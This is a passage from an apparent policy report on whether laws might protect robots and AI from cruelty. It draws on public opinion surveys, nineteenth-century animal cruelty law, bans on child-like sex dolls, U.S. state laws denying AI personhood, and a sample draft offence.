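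The two surveys found very different levels of support for a ban. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% were against it. In AIMS, support was 66%. Part of the gap comes from how the answers were counted. The AIMS figure leaves out people with no opinion, and leaving out those who told Dreksler and colleagues that they did not know or took neither side raises the 31% to 43%. The samples also differ, because Dreksler and colleagues found their members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. When Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, 57% supported a ban, nine points lower than in their main sample. The remaining 14-point gap may come from the wording or from the months between the surveys.

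People on Prolific also expressed less moral concern for AI than the main AIMS sample, even after Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, politics and experience with AI. The figures for support, 22% for protecting AI without subjective experience and 43% for protecting AI with it, may therefore be somewhat too low for the country as a whole.

### Whether people accept what the question assumes

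Nearly all these questions are about a hypothetical sentient AI. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey by Martínez and Winter that Dreksler and colleagues cite, also concerns this hypothetical. It covers general legal protection, legal personhood and standing (the ability to bring a case in court). Support for protecting sentient machines would help a cruelty law only if people believed that the machines they encountered felt something.

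The public may be very hard to convince that an AI has feelings. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a study he ran with Ali Ladak in which participants imagined meeting a new colleague called Emma on an hour-long video call in the year 2200. Emma is friendly and indistinguishable from a human, but turns out to be an AI. The researchers told participants that experts unanimously agreed that Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70% credited an ant with more sentience than Emma. The result changed little when participants imagined that they had known her for a year, that she had a perfectly humanlike robot body, or that she was a digital copy of a human brain.

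If people won't believe that Emma has feelings, much of the support for protecting sentient AI could disappear when they meet a real machine. Caviola warns against drawing strong conclusions from the result, because people are bad at predicting how they will react to things they have never experienced. Their answers also depend on how concrete the question is. When Dreksler and colleagues asked in general terms when AI would have subjective experience, the median member of the public gave it a 50% chance by 2050.

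Darling expects people to protect machines that they know feel nothing, so disbelief in Emma's feelings is less of a problem for her argument. Some evidence supports her. In the game where participants could harm a chatbot for money, most did not believe that it could suffer, and Caviola reports that many of those who chose not to harm it called doing so "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. Researchers cannot measure this kind of concern by asking people to assume that the machine is sentient.

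All the public samples described here come from the United States, and attitudes may differ elsewhere. Caviola notes that people in Japan, for instance, are more inclined to attribute sentience or even souls to nonbiological things.

### How opinion could divide

Caviola outlines three ways society might respond as AI comes to seem more sentient. Most people might remain sceptical for decades, or even indefinitely. They might gradually come to believe that AI is sentient, perhaps because many of them have AI friends or partners. Or the public might stay divided, with experts on both sides and no test to settle the matter.

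Caviola fears that in the last case AI rights could become a partisan issue like abortion, with groups taking fixed positions and careful argument becoming difficult. Financial interests could harden these positions, since AI rights might raise prices or require companies to pay their machines. He compares this with the way people deny that animals have minds when admitting it would make eating them uncomfortable. He thinks widespread violence is unlikely.

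There is little sign so far of a deep political split. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, liberals and moderates were more favourable to robot rights than conservatives, by at least 0.21 points on a scale four points wide. The gap between people under 35 and older people was slightly larger, at least 0.28 points. These averages cover all eleven rights, so they don't show whether liberals and conservatives would disagree about cruelty. Politics is also not the only influence, since Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific participants were more liberal than the main sample but less concerned about AI.

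A cruelty law would cost companies and taxpayers much less than wages or independence for AI, so it should be easier to keep out of a partisan fight. But opponents could describe it as the first step towards wages and independence. The lower score for the version that used the word "right" suggests that this argument might work.

### Votes, money and punishment

Caviola points out that people could believe an AI is sentient, and even that it matters morally, without considering this when they vote. Dreksler and colleagues warn that their respondents may have thought little about the subject before, and that survey answers may not reflect people's priorities or what they would do.

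Public demand for protection, the third link of the forecast, depends on how much people care as well as on how many agree. Dreksler and colleagues found that 48% favoured legal protection for AI that feels and 28% opposed it. Suppose voters split the same way on a cruelty law for machines, and that 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents would change their vote over it (these last two figures are invented). The opponents might care more, perhaps because they make robots or resent being told what to do with their own. A politician who backed the law would then gain about 0.5% of the vote and lose about 0.8%, despite having the more popular position.

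Spending is a better test of how much people care. Caviola would look at whether they make real sacrifices for an AI, such as using money they had meant for themselves to relieve its apparent suffering. He thinks some customers might pay extra for an assurance that their AI companion is well treated. He also expects them to overlook systems that work in the background, much as people care for their pets and ignore farmed animals. Companies may find it cheaper to make a companion seem happy than to find out whether it is. People who would pay to protect their own companion might still not want a law protecting all AI companions.

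A cruelty law would also punish people, including some who broke only their own property. The statement about legal protection from harm and mistreatment doesn't mention a penalty or an owner. A survey could describe a man who hits his own robot dog with a hammer, explain that the dog whimpers but feels nothing, and ask whether he should be fined. Other respondents, chosen at random, would judge a man who smashes his own toaster, to show how many people would support a fine for almost anything. The researchers could then ask those who wanted to fine the robot's owner whether they would pay slightly more tax to enforce the law.

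## How public feeling shaped laws on animals and lifelike objects

In 1821 Richard Martin, the member of Parliament for Galway, complained at a London police station that two men had brutally treated a horse while backing a cart out of a narrow court. Only one of the men appeared, and the magistrate, who doubted that the law let him punish anyone for it, released him after he apologised. Jerry Anderson (2012) tells the story in *The Origins and Efficacy of Private Enforcement of Animal Cruelty Law in Britain* to show what an owner could do to an animal in public before 1822. That year Parliament passed what became known as Martin's Act, generally recognised as the first national law against cruelty to animals. The Act set a fine of between ten shillings and five pounds for cruelly beating a horse, cow or sheep, even if the offender owned it.

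Bills against bull-baiting failed in 1800 and 1802, a wider cruelty bill failed in 1809, and Martin's first attempt failed in 1821. When an alderman proposed adding asses to the 1821 bill, members laughed so loudly that the reporter from The Times could not follow his speech. The Act passed a year later included asses. Most guests at Darling's workshop in Geneva found the idea of a law protecting robots just as ridiculous. Ridicule is therefore poor evidence that a law will never pass, although many proposals that people laughed at have disappeared.

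British law protected livestock and working animals before pets, so it didn't follow affection. UK Parliament's *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* lists horses, mules, asses, cows, oxen and sheep, but not dogs or cats. According to The Victorian Web, Martin tried and failed in 1824 to extend protection to dogs, cats and monkeys. Parliament added dogs only in 1835, although pet-keeping was growing quickly among the middle class, as History Today's *A Donkey's Day in Court* notes.

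A more likely reason for the order is that people saw horses and cattle being beaten in the street and could do nothing about it. Lord Erskine, who had proposed the 1809 bill, complained that if a bystander objected, the owner "tells you that the animal is his own." If laws on machines developed the same way, they might first protect delivery robots that people kick on the pavement, rather than the companion robots that owners love at home.

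Martin enforced the Act himself. Within weeks he had two men arrested for whipping horses at Smithfield market. They said they did it to make the horses look lively for buyers, and the magistrate fined them twenty shillings each. In 1824 Martin and others founded the society that became the RSPCA, which brought 1,357 prosecutions in the 1830s and 71,657 in the 1890s. Much of the public disliked the law at first, and Parliament had to threaten constables with fines for refusing to serve a summons under it. Anderson argues that the public, the police and the judges learned a new standard of behaviour from the prosecutions.

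A determined minority got the law passed first, and wider public feeling caught up partly because of it. This makes the last two links of Darling's forecast easier to satisfy than they look, since a legislature can pass a law before most people demand one. But some people must want the law enough to pay for inspectors. In 1821, a year before Martin's Act, Maine made it an offence to beat a horse or cattle cruelly. There is no record that anyone founded a society to enforce that law, and it started no movement.

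### Henry Bergh's campaign

The American animal protection movement began with a lecture by Henry Bergh, a diplomat who had returned to New York from Russia in 1865. He described the suffering of the city's draught horses and asked his audience to sign a "Declaration of the Rights of Animals". According to the historian Susan Pearson's *The Inalienable Rights of the Beasts*, the signatories included John Jacob Astor and two Roosevelts. Bergh took their names to the state legislature in Albany, which chartered the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) in April 1866.

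A year later the New York State legislature passed a much broader cruelty law, *An act for the more effectual prevention of cruelty to animals*, which made it a crime to overload or torment an animal or to deprive it of food. Agents of the ASPCA could arrest offenders without a warrant, and the society received half the fines. *Enforcing Sympathy* (2019), a study of 55 court decisions, reports that 33 states had made cruelty to animals a crime by 1879. Pearson writes that every state had such a law by 1900.

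Courts had been reluctant to interfere with owners. In 1858 the Supreme Court of Texas threw out the indictment of a man who had beaten his own animal to death, although the statute covered "any person". The judges feared that malicious neighbours would use concern for animals as an excuse to pry into other people's private affairs. Owners of robots could make the same objection today. In 1874 a New York judge told a jury that pain is an evil, and asked it to decide whether the managers of a bus company had tormented an injured horse by making it work. The jury convicted them. The judge explained that causing an animal pain had not in itself been an offence before the 1867 law.

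### Fear of cruel people

Darling told Selinger that nineteenth-century campaigners realised they could not persuade society to protect animals by appealing to empathy, so they began to argue that people who were cruel to animals would be cruel to humans. She said they had no evidence, but the claim caught on because better-off people believed that the lower classes beat their animals and needed restraining.

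Historians largely agree with her about class in Britain. Of the 159 offenders whose occupations the society recorded between 1838 and 1841, all but one were working class. Parliament banned bear-baiting but did not ban fox hunting. William Windham, who opposed the 1809 bill, mocked it as a measure for "harassing and oppressing certain classes among the lower orders". Anderson also gives less sinister reasons for the prosecutions. Working men handled most of the animals, and the society's inspectors had no right to enter mines, slaughterhouses or laboratories. Class prejudice does not explain every ban, since Parliament outlawed cockfighting in 1835 despite its upper-class following (Huggins, 2024).

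Pearson's research is harder to reconcile with Darling's account of the campaigners' argument. She finds that American campaigners did argue from the suffering of animals. They borrowed this method from the antislavery movement, which had based the rights of enslaved people on their capacity to feel pain. A Massachusetts magazine called *Our Dumb Animals* printed pictures of a horse before and after its owner removed a harness that forced its head up, and another of men pulling a cart while an ox in human clothes whipped them. Such pictures encourage sympathy for the animals, not concern that a man who mistreats his horse will also hit his wife.

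Concern about the driver came more often from judges. Pearson (2005), in *The Cow and the Plow*, found that courts interpreting the new laws paid less attention to animal suffering than to human morality and the danger that cruelty posed to society. *Enforcing Sympathy* accepts both motives but calls the desire for social control the "more compelling" reason for the laws. The historians disagree partly because they use different evidence, with magazines showing what reformers wanted readers to feel and judgments showing what courts were prepared to enforce. Neither kind of source shows why legislators in Albany voted as they did.

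Darling is right that nobody had evidence that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and that the claim still helped campaigners. But they used it alongside appeals to sympathy, not after those appeals had failed. Her forecast also depends on people accepting a law to protect something they know cannot suffer, whereas the American campaign spent much of its effort persuading people that animals do suffer.

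Before these statutes, courts sometimes punished cruelty as a public nuisance, purely to protect onlookers. An 1834 indictment in Washington accused a man of beating a cow to death in the street "to the terror and disturbance" of the citizens. A similar rule for robots would cover someone who smashed one in a shopping centre but not someone who did it at home. In 1827 a Virginia court applied the same doctrine to slavery. It said it could punish a master for violently beating an enslaved person in the market place, as it could for beating a horse, because the spectacle disturbed the public. It held that it had no power to try him for the beating itself.

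### Which animals people protect

Modern American law treats animals with similar capacities very differently. Most states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty statutes. Farmers in most states may keep a pregnant sow for months in a cage too small to turn around in, but someone who kept a dog that way would risk prosecution. The 1958 federal law that requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them excludes poultry, although chickens make up more than nine billion of the roughly ten billion land animals that Americans slaughter each year. Horses are livestock too, but the last American plants that slaughtered them for meat closed in 2007, and Congress has repeatedly refused to fund the inspections they would need to reopen.

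These differences fit Darling's view that people protect the animals they feel affection for, but they also match differences in economic cost. A ban on sow crates would raise the price of pork, whereas few Americans would notice a ban on eating horses. The protection of whales also has more than one possible explanation. An album of humpback songs came out in 1970, Congress protected marine mammals in 1972, and the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. By then whalers had also brought several species close to extinction, which would have been a reason to stop even if the public had never heard the songs.

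Spending on endangered species is a more systematic test, because officials must choose among hundreds of species under one law. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman compared how well scientific characteristics and what they called visceral ones predict the American government's decisions. The scientific characteristics included how endangered a species is and how few close relatives it has. The visceral ones included its size and whether people consider it a higher form of life, and these had a much greater influence. An earlier version, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), reports that spending heavily favoured large, well-known birds and mammals, while eels, wild toads and all plants received very little. Bald eagles and grizzly bears attracted a lot of attention despite being in relatively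 little danger.

Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago found the same preferences among the public. His national survey asked how important it was to save each of 247 threatened or endangered land animals. Bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels ranked lowest. High Country News reported that federal spending showed similar biases. The government spent almost $5 million for each Florida panther it helped to recover and almost $1.5 million for each California condor, but little or nothing on the Tooth Cave spider.

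Some of that gap may reflect cost, since a panther needs far more land than a spider. But cost doesn't explain how much people say they would pay to protect a species. *Public decides worth of endangered species based on looks first* (Hance, 2008) describes an analysis that combined 60 studies of this question and found that the public cared most about how attractive a species seemed. Large sums don't always reflect affection, though. The northern spotted owl received $26.4 million over three years, although it is a subspecies whose nearly identical relatives are in little danger, according to Harvard Magazine (1999). Protecting it had led to controls on logging, and disputes over such controls draw money whether or not people like the animal.

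Conservation spending is indirect evidence about cruelty law, because officials who divide a budget are not deciding what to make a crime. It does show that the public and the government favour the same appealing animals, even where appearance is irrelevant to the law's purpose.

### Octopuses and crabs

Scientific evidence can also extend legal protection to animals that few people find lovable. In 2021 the British government was preparing a law that would require it to consider the welfare of sentient animals when making policy. It commissioned a review from Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics, who examined more than 300 scientific studies on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They looked for eight kinds of evidence, such as whether an animal has pain receptors connected to its brain, tends its wounds, or will give up a reward to avoid injury. The review concluded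 that these animals are sentient, and the government added them to the bill, which became law in 2022 as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act.

Affection can't explain the whole change, because crabs have few admirers, unlike octopuses. However, the Act requires little of anyone. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to animal welfare, and it did not make it an offence to boil a lobster alive. The science led to only a small change in the law, so the people who sell and eat crabs had little reason to resist it.

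Darling's forecast doesn't depend on evidence of suffering, and no such evidence would exist for a machine that feels nothing. If experts came to believe that a machine could suffer, lawmakers could extend protection to it as they did to crabs, because of the evidence and without much public affection.

### Bans on child-like sex dolls

Legislatures have restricted what people may do with lifelike objects that cannot feel. Several American states ban owning or selling sex dolls that resemble children, and some of these laws could apply to robots. A 2024 bill in Kentucky defined the banned object as a "doll, mannequin or robot", according to Kentucky Lantern's *Ban on child sex dolls, using AI to make child porn clears hurdle* (2024). Florida's legislature unanimously passed a ban in 2019, with up to five years in prison for a second offence, according to CBS News' *Governor DeSantis Signs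 Ban On Child-Like Sex Dolls*. Texas legislators later voted unanimously to raise their state's penalties, according to the Dallas Observer.

Supporters say the bans protect real children. KJZZ's *Hobbs signs into law a ban on child sex dolls* (2023) reported that the sponsor of Arizona's 2023 law called the dolls "a gateway" to abuse. In September 2026 the British government backed a bill to create a specific offence of making, selling or owning such a doll. Its announcement, *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls*, says police have found the dolls while investigating suspected abusers. It also quotes children's charities, which fear that the dolls desensitise their users and make abuse seem normal.

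This is the indirect-duty argument, and legislators have accepted it without proof. Reason's *Florida Makes Possessing Child Sex Dolls a Felony* objects that using a doll has no victim. It quotes a 2019 Australian government report that called the evidence very weak and found almost no studies of the effects of using dolls. A charity quoted in the British announcement says there is no comprehensive evidence that the dolls prevent offences either. Both statements can be true, so the disagreement is about who should have to prove their case. Where children might be at risk, legislators have put that burden on the dolls' defenders.

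The bans on child-like sex dolls show that a legislature will make it a crime to use a lifelike object in private because of what the user might do to people. They are a poor precedent for laws that protect robots because people grow attached to them, since nobody supports the bans out of affection for the dolls. The UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026) provides for the authorities to seize the dolls, and an owner who destroyed his would be doing what the law's supporters want, whereas a cruelty law for machines would aim to keep the robot intact. The bans also depend on the particular horror people feel at child abuse, so the same legislators would not necessarily vote to protect a robot dinosaur.

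Some laws protect lifeless things because people care about them. In England, the owner of a listed building commits a crime if he demolishes it without consent. Many American states punish the abuse of a corpse, which nobody owns in the ordinary sense. These laws are closer to what Darling predicts, since they restrict owners, or apply where there is no owner, and protect things that cannot feel. But a corpse was once a person, with relatives who can be hurt, and a listed building has a history that many people share. A new robot has neither, though one that a family had kept for twenty years might begin to acquire something similar.

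### Cruelty videos and violent games

The United States Supreme Court has been much less willing than legislatures to let offence or unproved claims of wider harm justify restricting speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), it considered a federal law against making, selling or possessing depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Congress had aimed the law mainly at videos in which people crush small animals to death for viewers' sexual gratification. Prosecutors used it against Robert Stevens, who sold films of dogfights, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

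The justices struck the law down by eight votes to one. They noted that Americans had long prohibited cruelty itself, but refused to let the government ban a new category of speech by weighing its value against its harm to society. The law was so broad that it could have covered hunting videos. Public revulsion still led Congress to pass a narrower law on crush videos before the end of the year.

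A year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. The majority said that the studies showed correlation, not causation, and that the effects they reported were small and hard to distinguish from those of cartoons. It added that disgust is not a valid reason to restrict expression.

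Neither decision would prevent a state from punishing someone for smashing a robot, because that is normally conduct rather than speech. For ordinary conduct, American courts usually ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason for the law, and a plausible worry about spillover might be enough. A law against publishing videos of robot abuse would be much harder to defend. Prosecuting an artist who destroyed a humanoid on stage might be too, if the state objected to the artist's message.

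Chatbots are harder to protect by law than robots because users can mistreat them only by sending words or other content. A law against abusing chatbots would therefore restrict speech directly. The state would need strong proof of harm, and evidence that virtual violence spills over into real life can easily fall short, as it did in *Brown*.

### How far the comparison with animals goes

The most important difference between animals and today's robots is that animals can suffer. Their suffering gave campaigners an argument that did not depend on whether people liked a particular species, and it gave judges a reason to apply the law widely. In 1881 the Supreme Court of Arkansas described its state's law as protecting creatures "from the largest and noblest to the smallest and most insignificant." In practice the law has fallen far short of that, but a campaigner for chickens can still say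 that a chicken feels pain as a dog does. Someone who wanted to extend a law from cute robots to ugly ones could not make that argument. Protection based on attachment would therefore probably stay narrower than animal law, or need the claim about spillover to widen it.

In a commentary in Verdict, a lawyer who supports animal rights argues that if a machine really has no inner experience, torturing it has no moral significance. He also argues that people's anxiety about how to treat robots reflects guilt about the billions of animals they mistreat now. Voters who agreed with him could still dislike seeing a robot beaten, but they would have a reason to oppose making it a crime.

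Robot manufacturers can also influence how much sympathy a robot attracts, and they have an interest in how the law treats it. A company whose delivery robots keep getting kicked might welcome a special offence for harming robots and have plenty of footage that arouses sympathy to support it, while a company that sells companion robots might oppose any rule that prevented it from switching off old models. The animal precedents suggest that businesses do not always win, since the New York bus managers lost in 1874, but that they can obtain large exemptions, as farmers did. A cruelty law for machines would probably include similar exemptions for factory testing and scrapping.

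Twenty-two years passed between the first British animal protection bill and Martin's Act, and another thirteen before Parliament protected dogs. Animals changed little in that time, so later campaigners could draw on the sympathy that earlier ones had built up. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it, and its users did not generally transfer their affection to its successor. Supporters of a law for machines would have to make people care about a whole class of machines while individual models were being replaced.

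Progress could be quick once there was an organisation. Within about a year of its founding, the ASPCA had a strong state law, officers who could make arrests, and a share of the fines to help pay for them, whereas the robot society that borrowed its name was mainly a website.

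## Existing law on robots and what a cruelty offence would cover

No country or American state appears to have made harming a robot a crime in order to protect the robot itself. Animal cruelty laws do not cover robots either. New York's, for example, covers every living creature except human beings, which excludes a robot dog even if it whimpers like a real one.

The law currently protects robots as property. In England it is an offence to destroy or damage another person's property without lawful excuse, and American vandalism laws are similar. A stranger who kicks a delivery robot to pieces can go to prison, but its owner is free to destroy it. The owner's wishes also matter in practice. The makers of hitchBOT did not want to press charges, so the police had no complainant.

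Several American states treat delivery robots as pedestrians. In *Why our brains treat AI like people and our laws don't*, the neuroscientist Masís-Obando calls robots' pedestrian status in Philadelphia "a good start" towards a legal category between persons and things. But these are traffic rules. In Florida, for example, a delivery robot on the pavement has the rights and duties of a pedestrian but must give way to human pedestrians. If somebody kicks the robot over, prosecutors would still have to charge him with damaging property, not with assault.

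Some charters come closer to a rule against cruelty. In March 2007 the South Korean government announced that it was drawing up a robot ethics charter, meant to stop people from abusing robots as well as robots from harming people. South Korea did not go on to make robot abuse an offence. A law it passed in 2008 to promote its robot industry allowed the government to issue such a charter, but only as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots. Under the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018), a set of voluntary principles initiated by the Université de Montréal, the development of AI should not encourage cruel behaviour towards robots that look or act like humans or animals. This principle applies to developers, so a company that sold a robot puppy for people to torture would violate it, but a customer who tortured the puppy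 would not.

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. The aim was to settle who pays when such a robot injures somebody, and nothing in the proposal would have stopped owners from damaging their robots. The Commission, which alone can normally propose EU laws, never took up the idea. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

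### State laws against AI personhood

Since 2022, several American states, starting with Idaho, have passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the Idaho debate from recordings of the hearings. Liebman is a law professor who favours legal rights for animals, so he is not a neutral observer, but he quotes the legislators at length.

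Tammy Nichols, a Republican, introduced the Idaho bill in February 2022. Her first version denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included humans and companies. Within a week she replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and made an exception for corporations. She told senators that the farming industry had brought her the issue because it feared that legal personhood for farm animals would hurt business. She also admitted that nobody was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho, and called the bill "proactive".

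Her example about machines was a planned brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, were preparing to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone involved had mentioned rights for the robots, and Houston had banned the business. Another supporter, Senator James Patrick, told his colleagues, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count."

The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It took effect in July 2022.

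Utah followed with a longer list. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognizing it in, eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, weather and nonhuman animals. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, also a Republican, said he had laughed when a constituent suggested it. He changed his mind after reading about environmentalists who used personhood as a weapon in court, and he gave legislators the examples of a river, a zoo elephant and dairy cows. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list, and concludes that most of these states have not debated AI consciousness as a separate issue.

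Tennessee enacted a law in April 2026 that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors promoted the measure in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), where they mentioned chatbots running for office and companies with AI chief executives. Representative Michele Reneau added that people had "formed intense emotional attachments to AI", and that some of these cases had ended in suicide. Her co-sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life".

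Reneau's reasoning complicates Darling's forecast, because she treated people's attachment to machines as grounds for a legal definition that excludes them. This was one of several reasons, and nobody knows how many members voted because of it. A person can also think that teenagers should not fall in love with chatbots and still hate to see a robot dog beaten. But attachment can evidently support opposite kinds of law, depending on whether legislators see the attached person as a constituent to satisfy or a victim to protect.

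According to Liebman, North Dakota's 2023 law provides only a general definition of "person" for reading other statutes. The original bill would have prohibited the state from granting personhood to AI, but legislators removed that prohibition before passing it.

Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 in March 2026 for House Bill 3546, which would have barred AI from having the status of a person, but the bill has not become law. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) dates the last action on it to 21 April. All three of sponsor Cody Maynard's AI bills that session stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). He said he would look at bringing some of the ideas back.

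Maynard mainly worried that companies would blame their software. If a self-driving car causes a crash, he wants the company to be responsible, and he thinks declaring that AI is not a person will ensure this. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he also said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and mentioned stories of people trying to marry their AI companions.

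Kentucky may take up a similar measure in 2027. Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill that would make clear that AI systems, software and machines are not human and cannot count as persons under state law, according to LEX 18. She wants to prevent criminals from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI they used. Camuel is a Democrat (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*), so opposition to AI personhood extends beyond the party behind the laws in Idaho, Utah and Tennessee. So far there is only her request and a description of the bill, and the wording could change.

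### Would such a ban stop a cruelty law?

Idaho shows that a ban on personhood can coexist with a cruelty law. Its ban denies personhood to animals in the same sentence as AI, yet the state still punishes people for torturing animals and requires them to provide wholesome food and clean water. Before the vote, Senator Lee Heider warned that without the bill, someone who kicked a cat "could be arrested for kicking a human across the street". Under the ban, Idaho can still prosecute that person for cruelty to the cat. Legislators also put the new section in the part of the code about who can be a party to a civil lawsuit. The parties to a cruelty prosecution are the state and the accused, so the animal or robot does not need to be a party.

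Utah's law requires more care because it defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual", or those of a person other than an individual, such as a company. This could mean all the rights and duties that people or companies have, in which case a ban on torturing robots would fall far short of granting personhood. But the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sued to overturn the law in January 2025, claimed that it stops the state from granting any legal right to anything that isn't human.

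That broad reading would also cause trouble for Utah's animal cruelty law. Liebman argues that cruelty laws give animals rights because they impose duties on people for the animals' sake. If he is right and the ban covers every right, it forbids rights that Utah's criminal code already gives animals. The Utah Attorney General's Office (2025) rejected this reading in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, telling the court that the ban "does not strip away existing rights". The judge dismissed the case in May 2025, ruling that it was not a dispute the court could decide, so the definition's meaning remains untested.

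Even on the broad reading, a ban on robot rights might still allow a law that protects unfeeling robots because people are fond of them. On Liebman's account, a cruelty law creates a right because its purpose is to benefit the animal. The robot law has a different purpose, so by the same test it gives the robot no right that a ban could forbid.

Utah law bars the state from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Suppose Utah also made it an offence to torture a social robot, and a man was charged with setting fire to his robot dog. His lawyer might argue that the personhood ban makes the offence void. The prosecutor could reply that the offence gives the dog no power to sue, own money or make a contract, and imposes no duties on it. She could add that the ban also covers nonhuman animals, so the same argument would invalidate Utah's law against torturing cats. Even if a court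 accepted the argument, the legislature could write an exception. An article in The Regulatory Review objects that laws like Utah's permanently close the question of AI personhood, but the state's lawyers told the court that later legislatures may amend or repeal this one.

Utah's ban would matter more if the new law let a guardian sue in the robot dog's name, or ordered the man to pay damages into a fund that the dog owned, because those provisions would give the dog some of the legal powers of a person. The ban would also restrict a city more than the state, since it applies to local governments and a city council can't amend state law. Salt Lake City would have to persuade a court that its ordinance against robot abuse did not grant personhood.

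Tennessee's definition of a person, which excludes machines, would hardly affect a cruelty law. Such a law would punish any person who torments a protected machine, so a robot could not be guilty of the offence.

Bills that deny feeling as well as personhood could have more effect. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law, according to a summary of the bill. Under a similar bill in Ohio, no AI system could count as conscious or self-aware. If Missouri passed its bill and later made it an offence to torture "any machine capable of suffering", the offence would cover nothing, even if scientists had found that some machines could suffer. The bill would not affect an offence that described machines by how they look and move. These bills would therefore obstruct the protection DataEthics expects, based on a machine's possible experiences,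 more than the protection Darling expects, based on people's attachment to machines.

A personhood ban could still discourage a cruelty law without forbidding it. The Regulatory Review compares such bans to a 1996 provision that stopped an American health agency from spending money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, even though the provision did not ban that research. Legislators might similarly treat a personhood ban as settling how the law should treat robots. The sponsors did not present their bans that way, though, at least for animals. Brooks said there were ways to preserve the things on his list without calling them persons, according to KSL's *What is a person?*, and a colleague who supported him pointed out that Utah already had ways to ensure humane treatment of animals.

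### Drafting the offence

American legislators who wanted to protect robots could start from the Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced criminal law in many states. It makes it an offence to subject an animal to cruel mistreatment purposely or recklessly, with exceptions for veterinary practice and scientific research. A version for robots, using Darling's suggestion about which machines to include, might have these parts:

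1. A protected machine is a robot with a body that acts partly on its own and that its maker designed to interact socially with people.
2. Nobody may beat, burn or break a protected machine, whoever owns it.
3. A person is guilty only if he does this purposely or recklessly, and knows what kind of machine it is.
4. The offence does not cover repair, genuine testing or research, recycling, or defending people or property.

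Applied to six cases in which someone acts deliberately, the draft gives these results:

| What someone does | Protected machine? | Forbidden act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks his own robot dog at home | Yes | Yes, if the kicks amount to a beating | Offence |
| Posts a video of it | Yes | The kicking is, the posting is not | Offence for the kicking only |
| Insults a chatbot | No, it has no body | No | No offence |
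| Deletes a companion character | No, it has no body | No | No offence |
| Retires an AI model | No, it has no body | No | No offence |
| Kicks a social robot to test its balance | Yes | Yes | No offence, because of the exception for testing |

It is unclear which robots the draft covers. Marty, a supermarket robot that looks for spills, has a name and googly eyes. A prosecutor would say that the eyes can only be there to make it sociable, and the defence would say that they are decoration. A Roomba is clearly a cleaning tool, even if its owner talks to it. Identical robot dogs might have a different status if one company sells them as companions and another sells them to university laboratories. A cheap talking toy probably qualifies, so the draft would apply to a teenager who smashes his sister's old Furby.

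American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Legislators could avoid this by listing protected models by name, as Martin's Act listed horses, sheep and cattle. But new robot models come out every year, so legislators would have to keep updating the list, and companies would lobby to get their products on it or keep them off.

### Kicking, filming and testing

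A cruelty offence would most clearly limit property rights if it stopped a man from beating his own robot dog at home. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, supported Idaho's personhood ban because it regards the right to own and control animals and technology as fundamental. This is really an objection to cruelty laws, because they restrict owners' control, which personhood bans do not affect. However, American law has never given owners complete control. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government owed no compensation to traders after Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers they had acquired legally, partly because they could still keep the feathers or give them away. An owner who may use, sell, lend or switch off his robot dog, but not beat it, has lost much less than those traders.

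The prohibited act is harder to define. If the man turns the robot dog off first, it no longer whimpers or struggles, and smashing it looks much like smashing a toaster, yet the draft still forbids it. Legislators could limit the offence to robots that are switched on, but then anyone could avoid it by switching the robot off. If they instead made it an offence to cause signs of pain, an owner could turn off the sound. Laws protecting animals don't have this problem, because anaesthetising a real dog before killing it spares it pain.

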